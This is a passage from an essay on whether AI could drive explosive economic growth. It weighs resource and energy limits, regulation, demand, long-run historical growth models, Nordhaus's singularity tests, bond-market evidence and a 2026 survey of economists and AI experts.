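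Binder calculates physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. He, Moll and Imas could conceivably all be right, since goods that become almost free add little to GDP growth, but this is less likely during the construction boom. If half of all spending went on machines and factories, and production of them doubled in a year while everything else stayed the same, GDP would rise by roughly 40%.

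In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debated how far such calculations can be trusted. The sceptical side distrusts models outside the setting they were designed for. That is a fair objection to tables that describe the US economy of 2017. Besiroglu replies that countries catching up with richer ones have often had double-digit growth. Their growth is weak evidence about invention, because they could copy foreign technology, but it shows that power stations, factories and firms can expand by 10% a year even when people have to build and run them.

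### Energy, land and minerals

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits seldom calculate how much growth those limits would allow. Most minerals would allow a great deal. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital for the same output over the first several doublings. But mining makes up only about 1% of US output, so poorer ores would slow an industrial expansion only slightly.

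Oil is scarcer, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Binder's estimated growth rate falls from 120% a year to 65% if nuclear power supplies all the energy, or to 57% if solar panels and batteries do. These figures assume that plants run around the clock, and they don't account for delays or consumption. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which is far too little for a reliable supply, so 57% is probably too high.

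Solar power also limits the growth rate directly. Today's panels take about a year to generate as much energy as went into making them. Even if nothing else held growth back, an economy that ran only on such panels could double no faster than about once every eight months, which is still far faster than growth of 30% a year.

Waste heat limits the level of energy use, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Using 60 times as much energy as today would add heat equal to 1% of that sunlight, enough to warm the planet eventually by around 2°C on top of any greenhouse warming. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy growing by 30% a year would reach that level in about 16 years, and one growing by 2% a year would take about 200.

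Solar panels ease the limit that waste heat places on growth, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. More efficient machines would ease it further. Waste heat is still a good reason to think explosive growth on Earth could not last for many decades, but it would hardly affect the 10 to 15 years that Moll and Imas discuss.

Land might matter sooner. Natural resources, including land, account for about 5% of output. If machines can substitute for them as easily as the Solow formula assumes, a fixed supply slows growth only gradually. With a lower elasticity of substitution, the formula for weak links in the last section puts a ceiling on output, however many machines there are:

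| Elasticity between natural resources and everything else | Highest possible output | Average growth if output got there in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No ceiling | – |
| 0.5 | 20 times today's | 22% |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times today's | 9% |

At 0.3, a fixed input that now seems unimportant would rule out sustained double-digit growth over Moll and Imas's horizon. But that figure comes from studies of how machines replace workers, and land is probably easier to economise on. Builders put up taller buildings when land is expensive, and robots can work in deserts where few people want to live. The supply of *useful* land is therefore not fixed. The supply of land in central London is, however, and rich people competing for it could push up its price without adding to output.

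### Experiments that take time

Some delays in research may remain even with more machines. If AI speeds up early stages such as proposing hypotheses, later stages such as testing and checking can become the bottleneck.

Such a bottleneck would not by itself stop science from speeding up. A laboratory that runs the same number of experiments on better hypotheses will discover more, even as its list of untested ideas grows.

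Medicine has some of the longest delays. Perrigo's *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (2026) describes clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, as the bottleneck. Amodei has speculated that trials might take about one year once AI designs better drugs, since most trials now fail because the drug does not work. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* disagrees, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. Both could be partly right. A trial needs fewer patients to detect a large effect, but a one-year trial cannot show whether a drug is safe to take for five years.

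How much such delays slow progress depends on whether experiments can run side by side. Suppose every trial takes five years. If a country starts ten times as many trials a year and has enough patients for them, it gets ten times as many results a year after an initial five-year wait, so the trials only postpone the gains. But if each trial has to build on the result of the one before, four trials in a row take 20 years however clever the researchers are, which limits the rate of progress.

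Slow experiments are therefore a strong objection to the fifth assumption on Moll and Imas's list, at least outside software and mathematics. They are a weaker objection to Binder's calculation, in which the economy grows by copying machines that already work. But that calculation still depends on first developing robots that can do the jobs, and robots have to learn partly from the physical world.

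### Adoption and regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slow because firms have to reorganise their work around it. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and owners took nearly 40 years to redesign the buildings, production lines and jobs to make full use of electric power.

Binder replies that slow adoption can delay an industrial explosion but cannot stop it. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error", since AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because firms can use them without reorganizing. Moll and Imas explicitly reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers dropped into the economy.

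Binder's claim about delay holds for only some gains. Suppose AI could produce a one-time tenfold increase in output by improving how existing firms work. If firms took ten years to adopt it, growth would average 26% a year. If they took 20 years, it would average 12%, and if they took 40, as they did with electricity, only 6%. In this case slow adoption permanently lowers the peak growth rate, because the same gain is spread over more years.

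Machines that build more machines behave differently. They need only a few early adopters. In a simple version of Binder's model, investors put a share f of today's output into a fully automated sector every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. If it grows at a continuous rate g, and a unit of annual output takes v units of capital, total output doubles after

ln(1 + v × g / f) / g years.

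With v at 3 and g at 0.6, the economy doubles in about five years if investors contribute 13% of output, which is close to everything the US now invests in physical capital. If they contribute only 0.1%, it doubles in about 12 years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because the sector soon finances itself, but that delay could easily determine which forecasts for the next 10 to 15 years are right.

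The model assumes that the new sector can get land, grid connections and permission to build. Regulators could withhold all three. A lasting worldwide ban would cap the size of the automated economy, a slow approval process would delay it, and a limit on new power stations would cap its growth rate. For example, if regulators let electricity supply grow by only 5% a year, output could not grow much faster unless firms used less electricity per unit of output.

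Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously, but argue that blocking explosive growth would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. That would be hard to maintain while the potential profits were enormous and the cost of training AI kept falling. Binder likewise argues that if one US state bans robots, factories will move to a neighboring state, and that a country that refuses robots will fall behind its rivals.

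Competition of this kind has not always overcome restrictive rules. Asimov Press says London has a housing crisis even though people have known how to build homes for centuries, and blames the misuse of environmental regulation. Building there is clearly very profitable, but London does not grow just because other cities build more. Regulation is therefore more likely to determine where an industrial explosion happens than whether one happens anywhere. The bet concerns only the US, so American rules alone could decide it.

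### Who would buy the output

If machines replaced most workers, those workers would lose the wages they now spend. Imas examines this problem in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an imaginary island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Everyone lives on fish and coconuts, and each owner wants only 10 of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and the owners want 200 items in total. The machines could produce 10,000, so most of them stand idle.

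In Imas's model, firms produce only as much as people want to buy:

Y = κ / (1 − m).

- **κ** (kappa) is the spending that people would do whatever their income. It rises as goods become cheaper, up to a limit.
- **m** is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend, averaged over workers and owners.

If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, owners spend 20 cents, and labour receives 60% of income, then m, the overall share of each extra dollar that is spent, is 0.62. Output equals κ/(1 − m), so with κ at 38 it is 100. If AI cuts labour's share to 5%, m falls to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise κ only to 40, so output falls to about 52 even though machines have become far more productive.

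Imas does not expect this to happen, and the example itself gives some reason to doubt it. With κ at 40, output falls once labour's share drops from 60% to below about 57%, yet labour's share of US income has fallen by several percentage points since 2000 and the economy has kept growing. The basic model leaves out investment and allows hardly any new demand. If cheaper goods and new products doubled κ, output would stay at about 100 even with labour's share at 5%. Imas thinks wealthy owners would find new things to want, such as treatments that extend life.

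It is harder to judge whether investment would make up for the lost consumption. Owners' extra savings can pay for new machines, which also counts as demand. Imas calculates that investment would have to exceed half of output to fill the gap, and calls this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. Without them, interest rates in Imas's model cannot fall far enough to balance saving and investment, and output settles at about 37. In Binder's fastest scenario, investment exceeds 60% of output by the second year. Imas and Binder disagree about whether robots that build robots would offer enough profitable investments, and neither model can settle the question.

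Binder's best argument is that people still want far more than they have. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But poor people can't add to demand without money to spend. If few people could afford what the machines eventually made, the owners might stop building more machines.

Imas also describes a slower danger, based on a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In the model, automation reduces wages, so people save less and the stock of capital shrinks. The generation that already owns capital benefits, while later generations become poorer despite better technology.

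Governments could prevent both problems by giving people a share of the income from capital, as Alaska already does through a fund. A national fund would support demand without discouraging investment the way Imas thinks a tax on AI companies would. Lost wages therefore threaten growth mainly if governments respond too slowly. That risk is a reason to expect slower growth over the next 10 to 15 years, but not zero growth.

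## What the history of growth can show

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which makes a forecast of 30% look absurd. It looks less absurd against a longer record, because growth has sped up enormously over the past two thousand years. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong to list how long each doubling of world output took:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Average annual growth |
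|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

Anyone in 1700 who expected growth to stay at its usual rate would have been badly wrong. A further tenfold rise in the growth rate would be smaller than the rise that has already happened. But the table also supports the sceptics, since the growth rate stopped rising about 50 years ago.

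### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the long acceleration with two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: for most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer people. The second is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people use it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast. Together these assumptions give

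growth rate of population = g × P / s,

where P is population, g is how much each person adds to the growth rate of technology, and s is land's share of output. If s is one third, technology that is 1% better can support 3% more people. Because the growth rate is proportional to population, growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. In his simplest regression, each extra billion people raises annual population growth by about 0.52 percentage points.

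| Year | Population | Estimated annual growth | Growth that the regression implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1650 | 545 million | 0.23% | 0.28% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced by 1500. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The chance of this order arising at random is 1 in 24. That is suggestive, but the regions also differed in their crops and animals. And when Kremer fits his formula to the Old World,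 it predicts only about a sixth of the population density he reports for the Americas.

### Two projections

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. In Hanson's preferred version, revised in 2000, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. In the industrial period, it would eventually double every 6.3 years. If the next period speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, output will double every one to three weeks.

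That figure rests on three past jumps, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting societies. The model also overestimated later growth. It implies that the world economy would be growing by about 5.5% a year by 2020, when the industrial mode was due to become dominant, but output grew by less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's data account for better and more varied goods, which explains perhaps a third of the gap. The claim in a later version is only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

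*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) returns to smooth acceleration but adds random shocks, such as epidemics, whose effects carry over into later growth, so the model produces a range of possible histories. Roodman fits it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and finds that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. This corresponds to a "scale effect" of 0.55, where 0 would mean exponential growth and 1 would mean a growth rate proportional to output, as in Kremer's simplest model.

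Half of the model's possible futures reach infinite output by 2047. Under the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69. No historical record could justify such confidence, so the number shows how rigid the model is. Roodman does not expect infinite output. He suggests that output may still become vastly larger, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth may destroy something it depends on. In one of his simulations, the economy takes off, uses up its natural resources and collapses.

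### The curve that ended on 13 November 2026

Projections like these have a poor record. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production, and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Their formula was roughly

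population = 179 billion / number of years left,

and the years ran out on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes that they meant the date as a joke. A year before it, the formula gave 179 billion people, about 20 times the real number.

For decades the formula predicted population surprisingly well. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the final date. But the growth rate had peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, while the formula required 2.7% by 1990 and 14% by 2020. A quantity can stay close to a hyperbolic curve for a generation after the process that produced it has stopped.

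The link between wealth and births broke down. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. In Kremer's fuller model, people become richer once technology improves faster than population can grow. Above a certain income they have fewer children, so more output no longer produces more inventors.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore the link by turning money into researchers, as farming societies once turned food into people. A richer economy could pay for more copies of an AI researcher, which would revive the feedback from output to technology in the growth models described earlier. History gives some evidence that more minds produce more ideas, but Kremer's inventors were separate people with separate experiences, while copies of one system share the same blind spots.

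The dates in these forecasts also shift with the data:

| Curve | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population to 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson's hyperbolic curve, which he rejects | Output to about 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, with DeLong's estimates | Output to 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman, with his own estimates | Output to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, preferred version | Output to 2019 | 2047 |
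| Roodman | Population to 2019 | 2175 |

Nineteen more years of data moved Roodman's date back by 16 years, so infinity stayed about three decades away.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Nobody measured world output in ancient times, so Roodman multiplies estimates of population by an assumed income per person. He uses $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population. One group of researchers puts the margin of error in the population estimates at 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

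Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. Kremer had argued that random errors would hide the pattern he found rather than create it. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. This argument works well for random errors but less well for shared ones, and Roodman notes that historians have often copied or adjusted one another's numbers.

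Garfinkel's main argument would apply even to perfect data. Suppose output did not grow until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year. The economy would have grown faster when it was large than when it was small, so a regression on the whole period would find a positive scale effect, although growth had sped up only once. To tell a single jump from a long acceleration, we have to look at the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. When Garfinkel started his data in 10,000 BC and added later dates one by one, the scale effect did not become statistically clear until about 1750. Giving longer periods more weight, as Kremer prefers, makes it clear much earlier, but mostly because of one data point from around the beginning of farming.

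The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a series of separate exponential periods needs more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve and fits the data after 1500 very badly. Those are the best data we have, and they show growth rising repeatedly over four centuries, so if the Industrial Revolution was a jump, it was a very slow one. But Roodman's smooth curve also fits the Industrial Revolution imperfectly. When he fits the model only to data up to 1700, it gives a probability of about 10% to output as high as that of 1820. Growth since 1960 has also fallen further and further below what the model predicts.

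In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes, but points out that this need not make another acceleration less likely. Hanson's model of growth as a series of jumps leads to a more extreme forecast than the smooth curve does. The choice between the two matters more for why growth would accelerate than for whether it would. On a smooth curve, a larger economy is enough. If growth jumps only when people discover something like farming or industry, the forecast depends on whether AI is a comparable discovery, which can't be determined from ancient population figures.

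### Steady growth in the richest countries

The evidence against acceleration comes from much better data. US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and by close to 2% a year over the past 150 years. In that time Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. None of these raised the growth rate for long, so it is reasonable to ask why AI would be different.

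One answer is that growth would have slowed without them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that most productivity growth since 1950 depended on newly automated tasks, which supports this view. Another is that the US kept adding researchers while ideas became harder to find, and the two trends roughly cancelled out. Either way, steady growth is less natural than it looks. Roodman shows that when a growth model lets output influence every input, including population and technology, it hardly ever produces steady growth unless the modeller assumes it. Growth also didn't simply follow population growth, which fell in the US from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

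Some economists doubt that growth is even exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1 point a year, its growth rate falls from 1% to 0.5% over a century. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) suggests that in the distant past the annual gain changed from one era to the next, a pattern closer to Garfinkel's jumps than to Kremer's curve. These results weaken the idea that technology speeds itself up automatically, at least while people do the research.

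### Why catching up is different

Some countries have grown much faster than the US. Growth in East Asia peaked at about 12% a year, and small countries that find oil can briefly grow even faster. Equatorial Guinea's output more than doubled in 1997, and Guyana's grew by over 60% in 2022.

Catch-up growth like East Asia's slows as a country runs out of foreign technology to copy and farm workers to move into factories. Japan's economy grew about 10% a year in the 1960s but only about 1% a year after 1990. A country that already uses the best available technology can grow only as fast as people develop better technology.

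AI could blur this distinction. If it invented things faster than firms could build them, even the richest countries would have a backlog of unused technology, as Japan had in 1950. The East Asian record would then suggest annual growth nearer 10% than 30%. But an automated economy might grow faster than those countries did, because it could manufacture its workforce instead of having to educate workers and wait for children to grow up.

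### How much one history can prove

There is only one world economy, and each century's growth depends on the century before, so thousands of years contain very few independent observations. With so few, the estimated chance that AI will permanently raise the growth rate depends on which earlier inventions we think resemble it. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, illustrates this. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the trials are steam, electricity and computers, and only steam permanently raised the growth rate, the chance for AI is 40%. Without steam, it is 25%.

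Even *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the view that growth has accelerated over the long run, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit". People who expect explosive growth can fairly use the record to reject the claim that growth never changes much, but they cannot use it to predict when an explosion would happen or how fast growth would be. Still, even a little trust in the long-run pattern affects the forecast. Someone who gives Roodman's model 10% weight and is otherwise sure of steady growth should put the chance of an explosion by 2047 at about 5%.

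Sceptics can fairly ask for strong evidence that two centuries of steady growth are about to end, especially when a forecast says it will happen within a decade. But they can't treat 2% growth as a law of nature. The data cover only centuries in which employers could not copy workers, growth was far slower before 1800, and nobody has a fully convincing explanation of why it has been so steady since.

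## What current data, markets and experts indicate

If growth were about to accelerate sharply, some economic figures should already be changing. The Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus identified these figures in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) and checked US data for the expected changes.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus's model combines labour, which grows slowly or not at all, with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, firms keep shifting towards information capital, its share of income approaches 100%, and growth rises without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops adding to growth.

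In a 2017 draft of the paper, Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, information capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, when capital receives about 80% of income. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation. Growth accelerates only because the fast-improving input makes up a growing share of the economy.

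The published paper has six tests, which *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, summarises roughly as follows:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing down |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Prices were falling slowly, except for computers |
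| The capital stock grows faster than output | It was slowly shrinking relative to output |
| Information capital comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take over a century to dominate |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing down |

Only two of the six tests pointed towards a singularity, and in both cases it was about a century away. The wage test is the least useful, because wages soar in Nordhaus's model but collapse in Korinek and Suh's. Slow wage growth is therefore no evidence against the kind of explosion that Korinek and Suh model.

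The rise in capital's share of income is weaker evidence than it looks. Nordhaus notes in the draft that some analysts attribute much of it to housing or data errors. The rise also began long before firms had useful AI. The draft's tests use data that end by 2015, so they cannot reflect AI's effects since then.

A slow change in income shares is what we should expect early on, even in an economy that is heading for a singularity. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows at

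(σ − 1)/σ × growth of effective capital per worker,

where σ is again the elasticity and effective capital includes improvements in quality. With a σ of 1.25, the first term is one fifth. If effective capital per worker grows by 15% a year, the ratio rises by 3% a year, and a capital share of 40% rises by only 0.7 points in the first year. Nordhaus measured a rise of almost 0.5 points a year since 2000.

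The tests depend most on the assumption that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, stays constant. In his draft, Nordhaus puts σ close to 1 and sees no reason why it should be constant. Most computers so far have helped people work rather than replaced them. In Nordhaus's example, output per pilot doubles when an aeroplane needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. If AI moves many jobs from needing fewer workers to needing none, trends from before 2015 will be of little use for predicting what follows.

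### The boom in data centres

AI companies are spending heavily on data centres, and this can raise GDP even if AI never makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as output however it is later used. But investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If spending on data centres goes from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, and everything is produced domestically, it adds a percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 2%, it adds nothing the year after. Productivity gains from using the data centres could continue for much longer.

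Much of the equipment is also imported. A company that spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $700 million on imported chips, directly adds only $300 million to US GDP. Productivity gains are harder to find. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that in March, AI's effect on the economy as a whole was still difficult to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

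Employment has not changed dramatically either. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement of workers, but a 19% employment gap for young workers affected by AI. An earlier version of the research found a 13% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may explain part of it. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that there is little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service has barely changed.

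### Why ordinary figures cannot rule out an acceleration

Something that doubles every year can be too small to notice until shortly before it dominates. Suppose a fully automated sector produces 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. If prices don't change, the whole economy grows as follows:

| Year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% |
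| 3 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 7 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 31% |

For about the first four years, an economist with only GDP data could not tell this economy from an ordinary one. GDP data would also not show the doubling in the pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic, because one company's research is a tiny part of the economy.

Forecasters can use this argument to defend a forecast against almost any disappointing data, but such data should still change their estimates somewhat. Suppose someone gives explosive growth within ten years a 20% chance, and thinks today's ordinary figures had an 80% chance of appearing if such growth is coming and a 95% chance if it isn't. The figures should lower their estimate to about 17%. Ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence against an explosion in the mid-2030s and much stronger evidence against one in 2027.

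### What interest rates should show

Financial markets may be more informative than GDP because investors try to anticipate the future. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect explosive growth. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 15 years has little reason to save now and may want to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing push interest rates up. Rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they would see no point in saving.

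In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate = ρ + θ × g + p.

- **ρ** (rho) is impatience, the extra value people put on having things sooner.
- **θ** (theta) is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.
- **g** is the expected growth of consumption.
- **p** is the chance of extinction each year.

With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and p at zero, the rate is 3% if g is 2% and 31% if g is 30%.

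Chow and colleagues support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. When long-term real rates were higher, growth over the following 10 to 20 years tended to be higher. They found a similar relationship using surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. But none of these countries had growth near 30%, and the periods overlap so much that they contain few independent observations.

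In an earlier version posted online, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

There is a third possibility, because bond yields respond surprisingly little to a modest chance of explosive growth. A bond pays a fixed amount. To people who have become enormously rich, that amount is worth almost nothing, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on the futures in which growth stays normal. Suppose investors think growth will either stay at 2% or jump to 30% in 15 years' time. With the numbers above, the real yield on a 30-year bond would be:

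| Chance of the jump | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 17% |

Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but they do little to show whether investors give it no chance or a 10% chance. Many people who take explosive growth seriously would put its probability in that range.

### Bond yields in 2026

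Long-term US government bond yields have risen this year. The 30-year yield was 5.295% on 23 November, up 0.66 percentage points from its February low (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). The 10-year yield was 4.979% on 1 December (Morningstar, *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations*, 2026).

*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields between late February and September was in real yields, so higher expected inflation does not seem to be the main reason. In August, the Chinese financial site JRJ reported that the 30-year real yield had passed 3%, close to its highest since 2008, while expected inflation stayed near 2.4%.

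If the whole rise of 0.66 points were real and came from expectations of explosive growth, the calculation above would imply that investors had raised its probability from zero to about 18%. But there are more ordinary explanations. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links high real yields to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government is expected to borrow about $1.9 trillion over the full year. Investors also expect the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate in December.

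Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the government's deficit for higher yields. A fall in AI companies' share prices in November, caused by worries about tighter rules for data centres, provided a rough test. If AI had been pushing yields up, yields should have fallen too, but Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that they hardly moved. One week's trading can't settle the question, and stricter permits might delay AI without changing what investors expect over 30 years. But this year's yields can be explained without appealing to explosive growth.

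### How bonds respond to new AI models

A more careful way to isolate AI's effect is to look at how yields move when companies release new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this, and its July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI raised expected growth.

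To check whether the fall could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner or later after each one. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Falls that large would rarely happen by chance, even after correcting for testing many bonds at once. The changes after the other 13 releases were not statistically significant.

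Taken literally, the simple theory implies that each release made investors expect either slower growth, by about 0.05 points a year, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. If slower growth were the whole explanation, expected growth would have fallen by almost 1.5 points over 30 releases, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the wider bond market. Thirty falls in yields of 0.1 points would total 3 points, yet the 30-year yield was still about 4.7% in November 2025, so other forces must have pushed yields back up between releases.

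Several theories allow yields to fall while expected growth rises:

- **Unequal gains.** AI may enrich people who own shares while workers fear for their wages and want safe savings. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
- **More saving by the rich.** Wealthy people save a larger part of their income, so if they receive most of the gains, they have more money to put into bonds.
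- **Healthier public finances.** Faster growth brings in more tax. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more.
- **New goods.** Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new things to buy, such as treatments that extend life, people may want to save for them.

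The third theory has some evidence against it. If AI news made US debt safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that it did. The first theory is a bigger problem for using interest rates as a warning, because if it is right, yields could stay low until explosive growth begins.

I don't put much weight on the direction of the effect. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that the total effect of open and closed releases is hard to distinguish from zero. Andrews and Farboodi also found little response in the share price of Nvidia, whose chips most of these models depend on. It would be odd for news about AI to move government bonds but not Nvidia. Still, Andrews and Farboodi's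 result on bond yields is some evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy.

Markets may also be wrong. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds and profit without waiting 30 years, but only if other investors change their minds fairly soon. Someone who expects extinction has even less reason to place the bet.

### The survey of economists and AI experts

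Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, "superforecasters" with a record of exceptional accuracy, and the general public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sample consisted of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not firms were using it.

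| Scenario | Examples | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all programming jobs that take five days; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and cuts years of research to months or days | 14% |

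AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Each group's median forecast for US GDP growth was 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

The rapid scenario comes close to some definitions of superintelligence and includes robots that can work in any home or factory. In the growth models described earlier, machines like these could make growth explode. Yet the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in this scenario, and the experts as a whole expected around 4%. Even so, US GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion at 3.5% growth, compared with $43.7 trillion at 2.5%. Economists also expected labour force participation to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the fall. They expected the richest tenth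 of households to own 80% of all wealth.

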